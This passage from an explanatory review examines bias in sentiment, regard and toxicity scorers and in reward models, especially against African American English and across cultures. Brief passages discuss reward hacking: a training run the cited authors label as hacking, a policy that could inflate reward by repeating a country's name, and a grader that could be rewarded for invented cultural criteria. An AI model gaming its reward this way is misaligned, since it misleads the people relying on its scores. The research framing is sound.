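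*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several automatic scorers for instrument bias using Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences. Because those sentences are matched, any consistent gap must come from the scorer. The sentiment classifier scored sentences about women roughly 0.04 higher than those about men, and sentences with European names roughly 0.03 higher than those with African American names. A toxicity scorer showed no reliable difference.

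Regard, a measure introduced by Sheng and colleagues, is how a text portrays a group, whatever its overall tone. "The doctor wept for the patient she could not save" is sad but portrays the doctor favorably. A sentiment classifier might count the sentence against women, but a good regard classifier would not. In a test using a regard classifier, the gaps in regard were about 0.02 for both gender and race.

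Zhang and colleagues call the bias moderate for sentiment and weak for regard. "Moderate" overstates the sentiment gaps, which were only 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the standard deviation is large because the test sentences range from joyful to furious, so even a constant penalty for one group would look small by this measure. A gap of 0.03 could account for more than half of a measured bias of 0.05, but less than a quarter of a bias as large as the 0.13 difference between bakers and accountants.

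Other words can have much larger effects than names. Zhang and colleagues also scored 1,508 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a collection about stereotypes. VADER showed no significant difference overall, but in pairs about wealth the more stereotyped sentence scored 0.43 lower on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. They attribute this gap to the word "poor", which VADER's word list scores as negative. A developer who used VADER to compare a chatbot's answers about poor and rich people could mostly be measuring how the word list scores those two words. The toxicity scorer, which had treated the names equally, reacted strongly to "overweight" and "obese".

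Regard scores stayed stable across groups in several of the survey's datasets. This could mean the classifier is fair or, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that it misses subtle insults. A scorer that gave 0.5 to every text would pass any test on matched sentences, so developers also need evidence that the scores agree with human judgments of the text.

### Agreement with human ratings

In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared automatic regard and sentiment scores with human labels. The rank correlation was 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment, which they scored with VADER. They used 164 generated texts that people had rated as low in quality, to test whether the scorers still worked on clumsy writing.

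The correlation for regard is fairly high, but a correlation reveals almost nothing about bias between groups. Imagine a classifier that matches human ratings exactly, except that it adds 0.05 for one group and subtracts 0.05 for another group of equal size. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same average in both groups, the correlation is

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.99.

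Yet the classifier's scores would show a gap of 0.1 where people see none. A better check would compare the classifier's average error for each group, which requires human ratings of texts about both groups.

Dhamala and colleagues also shuffled the words in 1,489 well-written sentences. Even with the most swaps, the share with negative regard fell only from 23.9 to 21.7 percent, and the share with negative sentiment from 15.8 to 15.4 percent. They took this as further evidence that the scorers cope with poor writing. The result also suggests that the scores depend largely on which words a text contains, including names. Individual sentences may have changed labels more often than the totals suggest.

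### What masking the name would fix

Dhamala and colleagues removed people's names from one set of generated texts, continuations of Wikipedia sentences, before scoring them. Because the names could not affect the classifier's scores, any remaining gap between groups must come from the rest of the text or from chance.

A developer can also measure the name's effect by swapping names after the model has written the texts. Suppose the texts about Libya have an average score of 0.40 and those about Iceland 0.60. The developer replaces "Libya" with "Iceland" in the first set, and its average rises to 0.46. The name then accounts for 0.06 of the original 0.20 gap, and the other words account for the remaining 0.14. The opposite swap in the texts about Iceland would show whether the name has the same effect in a different context.

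Other clues to the group, such as "Tripoli" or a pronoun, can remain after masking, and removing them all may leave little to score. A placeholder can also make the text look unnatural, although this should affect both groups about equally. Masking does not fix the errors on African American English, because the classifier reacts to grammar and slang throughout the text.

Masking can also hide prejudice that depends on whom the text describes. "He was good with money" is ordinary praise for an accountant but may repeat a stereotype about a Jewish man. After masking, no scorer could distinguish these two uses. Human raters who see the unmasked text could, but they may be prejudiced themselves.

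Even with perfect scoring, the result would depend on how the developer samples the texts. In top-p sampling, the model chooses only from the most likely next words whose combined probability reaches *p*. With GPT-2, Dhamala and colleagues found that the group with the better scores changed from Christians to Muslims at a *p* of about 0.65. When they raised the temperature instead, the share of texts with negative regard rose from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for men. The gap shrank from 11 points to about 5, but only because the share rose more for women.

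## Toxicity filters and the loss of a dialect

A toxicity classifier estimates whether readers would find a text hostile or offensive. Its score is related to anger but is not an emotion label, since even a calm insult can be toxic. Developers have long used such classifiers to keep language models from producing abuse. In 2021, two research teams found that this also made the models worse at African American English. This was an early case of researchers tracing a classifier's errors to their effects on a language model.

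### How the dialect came to look offensive

For years, the standard toxicity classifier was Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues showed that it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. Speakers of African American English don't consider the first sentence toxic.

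Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Software estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in the dialect. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection of about 25,000 tweets (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the other, of about 100,000 (0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the inoffensive dialect tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English, the variety the software associates with White users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the dialect (94.3 percent against 87.5). It misclassified only 5.7 percent of all dialect tweets, so even if every error was a false alarm, at most about 12 percent of the dialect tweets were inoffensive (0.057 /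 0.463). Nearly nine in ten must therefore have carried the "offensive" label. The collection's makers had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, which probably explains part of this imbalance.

Annotators account for another part of the bias. Sap and colleagues collected five ratings from new workers for each of 1,351 tweets. Workers given no extra information answered "yes" 42.5 percent of the time when asked whether a dialect tweet could offend anyone. The share was 33.1 percent among workers told the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1 percent among those asked to consider the writer's likely race.

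The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but it doesn't establish which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Unlike Dorn and colleagues' later study of anger, the experiment had no reference labels from speakers of the dialect, so its false positive rates don't count friendly tweets that the original crowdworkers had wrongly called offensive.

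### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

To find out what such classifiers do to a language model, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2. All four learned from the same public collection of online comments with toxicity labels:

- DAPT continues the model's training on nontoxic comments only.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it writes.
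- GeDi uses a second, smaller model to change the probability of each candidate word.
- Output filtering generates ten drafts and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

The team measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on pairs of tweets. Each pair consisted of an original in the dialect and a version with the same content that crowdworkers had written in standard English. Output filtering leaves the model unchanged, but the other three methods raised perplexity on nontoxic tweets, and they raised it more for the dialect. Perplexity also rose on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic standard tweets and by 4.3 on the identity tweets, which means that the model gave each of their words, on average, less than a quarter of its former probability.

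Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between the dialect and standard English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the dialect, and with GeDi at high strength the ratio reached almost 400. GeDi's strength setting works much like 1/β in the formula for reinforcement learning. As it rises, a small difference in score makes the lower-scoring style exponentially less likely.

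Perplexity does not show what a user would see, so Xu and colleagues also had the models continue 50 tweets in each variety. Crowdworkers compared the results with continuations from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually made the writing worse, especially in the dialect. Workers judged GeDi's continuations better at staying on topic only half as often after dialect openings as after standard ones. One dialect tweet began with the writer confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

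Xu and colleagues blame the loss on the link between the dialect and the toxic label in the training data. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out another cause. They trained on comments and tested on tweets, and any disturbance to a model may do more damage to language it already predicts poorly. Continuing GPT-2's training on a random selection of the same comments, toxic or not, would have helped separate the two explanations.

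They also expect similar failures when developers control the sentiment of generated text, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad found racial bias in sentiment systems. They did not test this expectation, so applying the toxicity findings to emotion remains an inference.

### Filtering the training data

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) applied the filter earlier, to the training data. The DeepMind team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every document whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. Only 0.6 percent of C4 had a score of 0.5 or more, so most of the 78 percent that the strictest filter removed was probably harmless by Perspective's own scores.

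A list of blocked words had already removed much of the dialect text from C4. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) counted the documents that software classified as African American English and found 447,032 without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 percent. The collection as a whole shrank by only about 8 percent.

Welbl and colleagues reported loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Before their own filtering, the model's loss was 5.53 on dialect tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones, so perplexity was already about twice as high on the dialect (exp(0.76) ≈ 2.1). Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on the dialect. The two sets contained different tweets on different subjects, so the starting gap may partly reflect their content. The larger increase on the dialect after filtering is better evidence because it compares the models on the same tweets.

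Sentences about film actors gave the clearest sign that filtering can create a new gap. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filtered model was worse at predicting the sentences about women.

Loss can also understate the damage, as Welbl and colleagues prove for systems that filter finished drafts. Suppose a filter passes only one in ten dialect drafts but nearly all others, and the system keeps writing until a draft passes. If the dialect was rare to begin with, it becomes about ten times rarer. But for a draft of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the loss rises by only

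ln(10) / 20 ≈ 0.12,

so perplexity rises by about 12 percent. A developer who looked only at perplexity could miss the near-disappearance of the dialect from the output.

### When the score misreports the result

The second harm is bias in the tool that scores toxicity. Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in both varieties and scored the continuations with Perspective. They also collected human ratings of 100 continuations for each combination of model and variety.

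| Model and measure | Dialect prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered: prompts with at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter: same measure | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered: average human toxicity rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter: same measure | 0.02 | 0.04 |

After filtering, Perspective still detected toxicity for over 50% more dialect prompts than prompts in the other variety, while human ratings were similar for both. These results are hard to compare directly because the automatic measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the human measure is an average. The human ratings are also imprecise. The difference of 0.02 between the varieties has a standard error of about 0.05, so there could be a real difference in either direction.

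A check not limited to dialect supports the same conclusion more firmly. Among continuations from strongly detoxified models, human raters considered most of those that Perspective rated as very toxic to be harmless. Of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest filter, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

This can happen without any change in the classifier. A classifier might catch 80 percent of toxic texts and wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 correctly and 18 wrongly. If only 10 are toxic, it flags 8 correctly and about 20 wrongly. As a model produces less toxic text, more of its remaining toxicity score comes from the classifier's mistakes, and further training against that score mainly removes harmless text.

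The two harms need different fixes, since a better metric would not teach a model the dialect, and a model fluent in the dialect could still score badly. They can also hide each other, because a model that stops using the dialect triggers fewer false alarms and so scores better. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that when the same tool is used to filter a model's training data and evaluate the model, the tool's errors become part of the standard and go unnoticed.

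### What filtering achieved

Filtering did reduce toxicity. Across Welbl and colleagues' methods, human toxicity ratings fell broadly in line with Perspective's scores, and raters found the text almost as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent as before. On dialect prompts, average human-rated toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02, although with samples of 100 this drop could partly be chance. Speakers of the dialect also benefit when a chatbot insults people less.

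Not all of the discarded dialect text is a loss. Three native speakers who read samples for Deas and colleagues found that C4's blocked-word list had removed many texts that were inappropriate for a model to generate or that reinforced stereotypes. Even in the filtered collection, they thought 51 percent of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. A filter that removed only abuse and caricature would help the dialect's speakers, but these filters also removed ordinary speech.

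### Newer filters and newer models

GPT-2 is long out of date. Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its scores have already changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which an updated version labelled 49 percent fewer prompts as toxic than the original had. They also note that Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

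The filters that now select training data may have a similar problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove texts classified as African American English than texts classified as White mainstream English. The test counted a text as African American English if software gave it a probability of at least 0.8, but native speakers found features of the dialect in less than a third of the C4 texts that met this cut-off. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a quality filter is right to remove. The count of 13 may therefore be weaker evidence of bias against the dialect than it seems.

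*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audits filters for image generators using 4,616 prompts, which GPT-5.4 translated into five varieties of English. An open classifier called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4 percent of the same prompts in African American English. Random typos that changed the text by about as much, according to a numerical measure of similarity, had almost no effect, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the increase. However, the rate of wrong flags barely changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 percentage points for Jamaican English.

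OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in either variety, but it caught slightly fewer of the toxic prompts in African American English (26.9 percent) than in standard English (30.0 percent). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that both errors occur because classifiers judge how a message looks instead of what it does. Its experiments compare eleven languages, not dialects of English, so they support the argument only indirectly.

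Kim and colleagues reproduced the false alarms by training a classifier on standard English alone. When 1 percent of the training examples were in other varieties, the average gap in false positives fell from 11.5 points to about 0.1. This is encouraging, but the task was easy because the harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the toxic ones from a collection of risky prompts. The translated examples also kept the correct labels of the originals. Real posts in the dialect need new labels, which crowdworkers can get wrong, as Sap and colleagues' study showed. The discussion of remedies considers whether relabelling works better than automatic correction.

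Safety training in language models can respond to dialect differently than toxicity filters do. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused fewer requests when the instruction was in dialect, but their answers were more negative. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals. The study represented each dialect with one invented sentence, so the result may depend on the wording.

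The dialect is still harder for current models to predict. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in the dialect and their standard translations. Perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on the dialect, and even after an opening in the dialect, all six assigned a higher probability to a standard continuation. These ratios are probably too high, because Gemini wrote the standard versions and machine-written text tends to be easy for other models to predict. By contrast, people wrote the standard tweets in Xu and colleagues' pairs.

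The gap therefore persists, but its connection to toxicity filters is no longer clear. The dialect is rare in web text even before filtering, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models also often score standard English higher. The 2021 experiments could isolate the effect of detoxification because they compared each model with an untreated version of itself. The recent audits test finished models, whose developers rarely publish an unfiltered version.

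## Reward models tested on dialect and culture

Reward models score overall preference, and tone is only one part of that. If a reward model gives a reply in African American English a lower score than the same reply in standard English, it may be treating the reply as angry, unclear or ungrammatical, and the score does not show which. Tests of reward models are therefore only indirect evidence about emotion, but they are more direct evidence about training, since language models are trained to raise these scores.

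### Seventeen models and a dialect made by rule

Mire and colleagues tested 17 public reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a reply that should score higher and a reply that should score lower. They removed the items that contained computer code, which left 1,843. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and both replies in African American English, applying ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and ten pronunciation rules, which change the spelling.

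On the standard text, the models scored the right reply higher 78 percent of the time on average. All 17 did worse on the dialect, by 1 to 7 points, with an average drop of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

In one item, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model preferred a refusal in standard English but the answer "1234" in the dialect version. Another item, more closely related to emotion, asks where to have a sick dog put down, and the rules left this prompt unchanged. One model preferred a reply that offered emotional support and suggested seeing a vet when the replies were in standard English, but a flat refusal to help when they were in dialect. A single case is not enough to tell whether the model failed to detect the sympathy or penalized the wording.

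Mire and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little African American English in training. They ran a dialect classifier on the public preference data used to train 13 of the models, and the average score for African American English was between 0.05 and 0.08. The average was 0.39 for texts that speakers of the dialect had written or spoken.

The rewriting itself may also have caused errors. Speakers of the dialect found each grammar rule acceptable at least 91 percent of the time. Reviewers rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some of the rewritten replies are hard to read. For "Divide 45 by 9", the correct reply became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", where a rule had deleted the "is" before the answer. One model preferred the wrong reply, "22.5", which had no words to change.

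The same thing happened with the PIN, where the rules garbled the refusal and left "1234" unchanged. When the right reply is long and the wrong one is short, the rewriting damages mainly the right one, so accuracy can fall even if the model isn't biased against the dialect. Adding random typos to the standard text could measure this effect. Kim and colleagues used a similar control for their image filters, but this study had none.

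### The preference on text that people wrote

Accuracy measures how well a model picks the better of two replies in the same variety of English. Mire and colleagues also compared the scores each model gave to the standard English and dialect versions of each reply. They reported Cohen's *d*, which for paired texts is usually the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 17 models scored the standard English versions higher on average, with *d* between 0.44 and 1.03 and a mean of 0.68. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 means that the standard version scores higher in about 75 of 100 pairs.

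As a check, the team repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs consisted of a tweet in the dialect and a crowdworker's standard English version of it. This time six models favoured standard English, nine favoured the dialect and two favoured neither. The average *d* was −0.07, so the standard version would score higher in about 47 of 100 pairs.

A penalty for the dialect itself should have been larger on the human-written texts, which the dialect classifier gave an average score of 0.39, compared with about 0.10 for the replies rewritten by software. Instead, the signs were mixed and the penalty disappeared on average.

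Awkward rewriting could also explain both results. Software had rewritten the dialect side of the RewardBench pairs, and crowdworkers had rewritten the standard English side of the tweet pairs. A model that gives awkward rewriting lower scores would favour standard English in the first test and the dialect in the second, whatever it had learned about the dialect.

The human-written test also has weaknesses. The tweets were not replies to anything, so the researchers paired them with an empty prompt, which is rare in reward model training. The results also varied by type of model. Five of the 17 models were trained with direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, in which a text's score depends on how much preference training raised its probability. Four of these five favoured the dialect, three of them more strongly than any other model did. The other 12 split evenly,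 with five on each side and two neutral, so the overall majority for the dialect comes from the direct preference optimization models. Still, a developer could not fix all 17 models by adding the same bonus to every reply in the dialect, because these results suggest it would push several of them further from neutral.

A model with a neutral overall score can still misjudge the dialect's tone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took 2,019 tweet pairs, most of the same human-written set, and asked three language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models generally rated the dialect versions as more aggressive and less polite, which is consistent with the anger errors of emotion classifiers. These were not reward models, so the two sets of results are only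 loosely comparable.

The gaps grew when the models rated both versions together, although this was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Developers often use language models to compare replies side by side, so testing one text at a time could underestimate the problem. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets singly, but not reliably when it rated them side by side.

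### Replies steered toward standard English

Mire and colleagues gave the reward models dialect prompts generated by rules, each with a reply in the dialect and one in standard English. All 17 models favoured the standard reply, with an average *d* of 0.57. The average was 0.62 when the prompts were in standard English, so the user's dialect made almost no difference to which reply the models preferred.

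A penalty on the reply itself does not cancel in training, so the policy would learn to answer in standard English. Some models already tend to do so. In a multiple-choice test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation of a dialect opening 60 percent of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the dialect continuation 63 percent of the time. A reward that favours standard English would strengthen Phi-4's tendency and counteract Gemma-3's tendency to continue in dialect.

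The published effect sizes (*d*) measure only how consistent the reward gap is. How far a policy would move depends on the gap's size relative to the penalty β, so it cannot be estimated from *d*. The steering result also comes entirely from text generated by rules, so garbled spelling could explain some or all of it. The tweets could not be used to check this because they have no prompts.

It isn't clear that users want a chatbot to copy their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and others, in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They also cite interviews in which speakers said they were frustrated at having to switch to standard English to get good results. Replies in standard English may suit many of these users, as long as the chatbot correctly interprets what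 they write.

### A preference that changes with the task

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,200 reasoning problems, each worded in both standard English and African American English. Yang paired both wordings with the same correct answer and compared the scores, so only the dialect of the question varied.

Five of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to the standard question, and three to the dialect question. Averaged over all ten, the standard question scored 0.43 higher for programming problems, but the dialect question scored 0.08 higher for logic and 0.14 higher for planning. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All of these effects were small, with *d* no larger than 0.25. Some reward models use a much wider range of scores than others, so they affect the averages more.

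The model that a reward model is trained from could matter as much as the task. The research institute Ai2 built two reward models of the same size from Llama 3.1. The one trained from the base model favoured standard questions by 0.41, while the one trained from the instruction-tuned version favoured dialect questions by 0.19.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word or part of a word. Each token occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", or only in the standard ones, such as "regardless". Tokens from the dialect texts usually scored higher, which makes it unlikely that the models penalise dialect words wherever they occur. The result is weak evidence that the models favour the dialect, because the standard list contains formal words such as "Calculate", which would be an odd answer to the prompt.

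The table counts the models in each test that significantly favoured one variety.

| Where the dialect appears | Favour standard English | Favour the dialect | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rewritten by rule (Mire and colleagues) | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written texts without a prompt (Mire and colleagues) | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Questions with the same answer (Yang) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Single tokens (Yang) | 1 | 9 | 0 |

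Dialect changes the scores that most reward models give, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the model, the task and whether the dialect is in the question or the reply. The penalty is uniform only for replies that software rewrote.

The preferences for one question over another may not affect training, since a penalty shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out. Yang scored only correct answers and trained no policy, so the experiment does not show whether the dialect changes which answer scores highest. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues addresses this. All 17 reward models ranked the wrong reply first more often in the dialect, an error that gives the policy a wrong training signal. This is the best-supported harm in the two studies, although the rewriting probably caused some of the 4-point drop in accuracy.

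### Ten cultures and four replies

Tests across countries raise a different problem, because a reward model may process a reply's language well but lack information about what its readers consider appropriate. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called CARB. It has 8,576 prompts, each with four replies, one of them correct, so guessing would score 25 percent. The prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. Each culture corresponds to a language, so "Arabic" combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and "English" combines the United States and Britain.

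The researchers produced the correct replies by giving strong language models accurate background material. For the wrong replies, they gave models material about another culture, such as American customs for a question about China. A typical wrong reply therefore gets a custom wrong but may still have the right tone.

Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the best reply, scored highest, at 76.5 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9 percent. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, scored 73.0 percent. Developers have since released stronger language models. Safety was easy for all the models, and values were the hardest.

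Qwen3-235B scored higher in German (83.4 percent) and Chinese (81.4 percent) than in English (71.5 percent), and no model scored above 70.4 percent in Arabic. The questions differ between languages, so some sets may be harder than others. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that graders are most reliable for English-speaking readers.

One English item, which asks how to decline a colleague's invitation to go out after work, comes close to testing tone. All the replies are polite refusals. CARB counts the warmest as correct, in which the speaker would "love to join another time", and a brisker one that ends "Have fun tonight!" as wrong. The language models that gave their judgments in words had trouble separating such replies, and Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure. But readers may reasonably disagree about how much warmth a refusal needs, and CARB cannot show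 whether Americans and Britons differ on this because it puts them in one group.

University students checked 200 of CARB's sets per culture using source documents and machine translation, and the paper does not describe the students as members of the ten cultures. They agreed 72 percent of the time on whether the correct replies were appropriate and 81 percent of the time on whether the wrong ones were incorrect. Some of CARB's labels are therefore doubtful, and errors in the benchmark may account for part of the gap between 76.5 and 100 percent.

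### From the reward model to the policy

Unlike the dialect studies, Zhang and colleagues also measured how reward models affected the output of other models. In one experiment, each of 20 reward models picked the best of 16 drafts from four small language models, and the researchers scored the chosen drafts on three tests of regional and cultural knowledge. Reward models that ranked high on CARB mostly chose better drafts, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 over the 12 combinations of model and test. The average for M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, was only 0.27.

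In the other experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train 17 copies of the same Llama-based policy on prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, each with a different reward model. They then fitted a straight line to predict a policy's cultural performance from its reward model's benchmark score. The line explained more than 60% of the variation in performance (*r*² above 0.6) with CARB scores, but less than 10% (*r*² below 0.1) with M-RewardBench scores. A translated general benchmark therefore seemed nearly useless for choosing a reward model for these languages.

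The published scores suggest that this contrast is overstated. One of the 17 reward models scored 31 percent on M-RewardBench, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two replies, yet the policy trained on it did better than most. Without that model, *r*² for M-RewardBench rises from 0.02 to 0.35 on one of the tests and from 0.04 to 0.23 on the other. CARB's stays above 0.6 on both, so it is still the better predictor, but the translated benchmark also has some predictive value.

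Even a strong correlation does not prove that cultural errors in a reward model caused those in the policy. The 17 reward models differed in size, base model and training data. A reward model with better training data might score well on CARB and also produce a better policy for reasons that have little to do with culture, such as better handling of Arabic text.

GPT-4o wrote many of CARB's questions and translated prompts into the other languages. It also graded the two tests for which the researchers published the trained policies' scores, so some of the correlation could reflect replies that GPT-4o tends to score highly. That cannot explain all of it, because one of the three tests in the best-of-16 experiment had fixed answers and needed no judge. CARB's average correlation on that test was 0.70, as high as on the other two.

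A more direct experiment would train a second version of the same reward model on deliberately wrong labels for one culture, then compare the policies trained with each version. The correlation does make it more plausible that cultural errors pass into generated text. The evidence is less direct for emotion, because the tests measured cultural knowledge and helpfulness, not whether local readers would find the tone of the replies fitting.

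In one training run, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-scoring model, as the reward model. The policy's reward peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, while its choice of words became more random. They call this reward hacking, which means that a policy exploits flaws in its reward. But a policy that does this should get more reward, at least for a while. The falling reward looks more like unstable training, so this run is poor evidence that the policy had learned to exploit cultural errors.

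### What moves the score

To find out what the reward models respond to, Zhang and colleagues edited correct replies in four ways and measured how far the score moved. One published example is a Chinese reply that describes Chinese people as valuing harmony and the group. The edits were to

- reverse the content, so that the reply describes Chinese people as individualists;
- remove the label, so that "Chinese people" becomes "people";
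- translate the reply into another language, such as Spanish;
- rephrase it without changing the meaning.

If a model grades cultural content accurately, its score should change most when the content is reversed. The researchers tested this with five ordinary reward models and five language models on 300 replies about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Scores from the three models with the highest CARB scores did change most when the content was reversed, but scores from the other seven changed more in response to the surface changes. A policy trained on one of those seven could raise its reward by mentioning the country's name more often, much as a reply could score well with some emotion classifiers by naming a feeling.

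Some of these reactions are correct. Someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants the answer in Chinese, so a reply in Spanish deserves a lower score. Zhang and colleagues accept that a language mismatch will lower scores but think a good reward model should keep the effect small. The example about harmony is a generalisation about more than a billion people. If a reward model lowered its score when the reply no longer contained the words "Chinese people", it might be relying on a label, or it might be correctly penalising a vaguer claim.

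The results for the five language models are less direct because the researchers used the probability each model gave to the reply instead of asking it for a verdict. On CARB, the rank correlation between this measure and the models' actual verdicts was between 0.53 and 0.69, so a surface change could affect one without affecting the other.

### Think-as-Locals

Zhang and colleagues then trained language models to rely less on such cues. In their method, Think-as-Locals, the model reads a prompt and two replies, writes down criteria that suit the culture in question, and only then names the better reply. It learns through GRPO, with two rewards. The first is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The second measures how much the written criteria helped:

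log P(correct verdict, given the criteria) − log P(correct verdict, without them).

If a model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5 before writing anything, and its criteria raise this to 0.8, the second reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If they lower it to 0.3, the reward is about −0.51. The model thus learns to write criteria that lead to the labelled answer, but these criteria may not be true. An invented custom that favours the right reply would earn the same reward as a real one.

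The team tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.6 to 78.8 percent, above the 76.0 percent that the much larger Qwen3-235B scored on the same questions. A 32-billion-parameter version rose from 71.4 to 84.3 percent. On M-RewardBench the gains were only about 3 points. The trained model was more sensitive to changes in cultural content and less sensitive to changes in wording, especially when it wrote out its criteria.

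Much of the improvement probably came from the training data. RM-R1, a competing model, builds on the same Qwen model and also reasons before it judges. When the researchers retrained it on their own data, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5 percent. This suggests that the new method itself added about 3 of the 16 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained. Part of the data was the team's own collection of cultural comparisons, which may resemble CARB more than it resembles real users' requests.

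The gains are in the reward model's accuracy, but the paper reports no policy trained with it. Given the correlation across the 17 reward models, such a policy would probably do better on tests of cultural knowledge. It might still express warmth or pride in ways that local readers dislike, because the training labels mostly reward getting a culture's customs right.

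## Training a chatbot on a simulated user's feelings

A general reward model scores tone along with everything else people like in a reply. RLVER, a training method that Wang and colleagues at Tencent published in July 2025, rewards only emotion. One language model plays a user with a problem, and a second tries to comfort that user and is trained to make the user's final mood score as high as possible. If the score is more accurate for some cultures than others, the reward has no other part that could offset the error.

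### How the simulated user works

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a test for chatbots introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Each user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and an intention hidden from the chatbot. There are eight possible intentions. Some users want practical advice, for example, while others want someone to listen or to agree that they are not at fault. A language model writes the profiles, including rules for which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's mood.

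After each reply, the model playing the user answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the reply fits the hidden intention and how the character feels about it. It then outputs a change between −10 and +10, which the software adds to a mood score that ranges from 0 to 100. A second prompt produces the user's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

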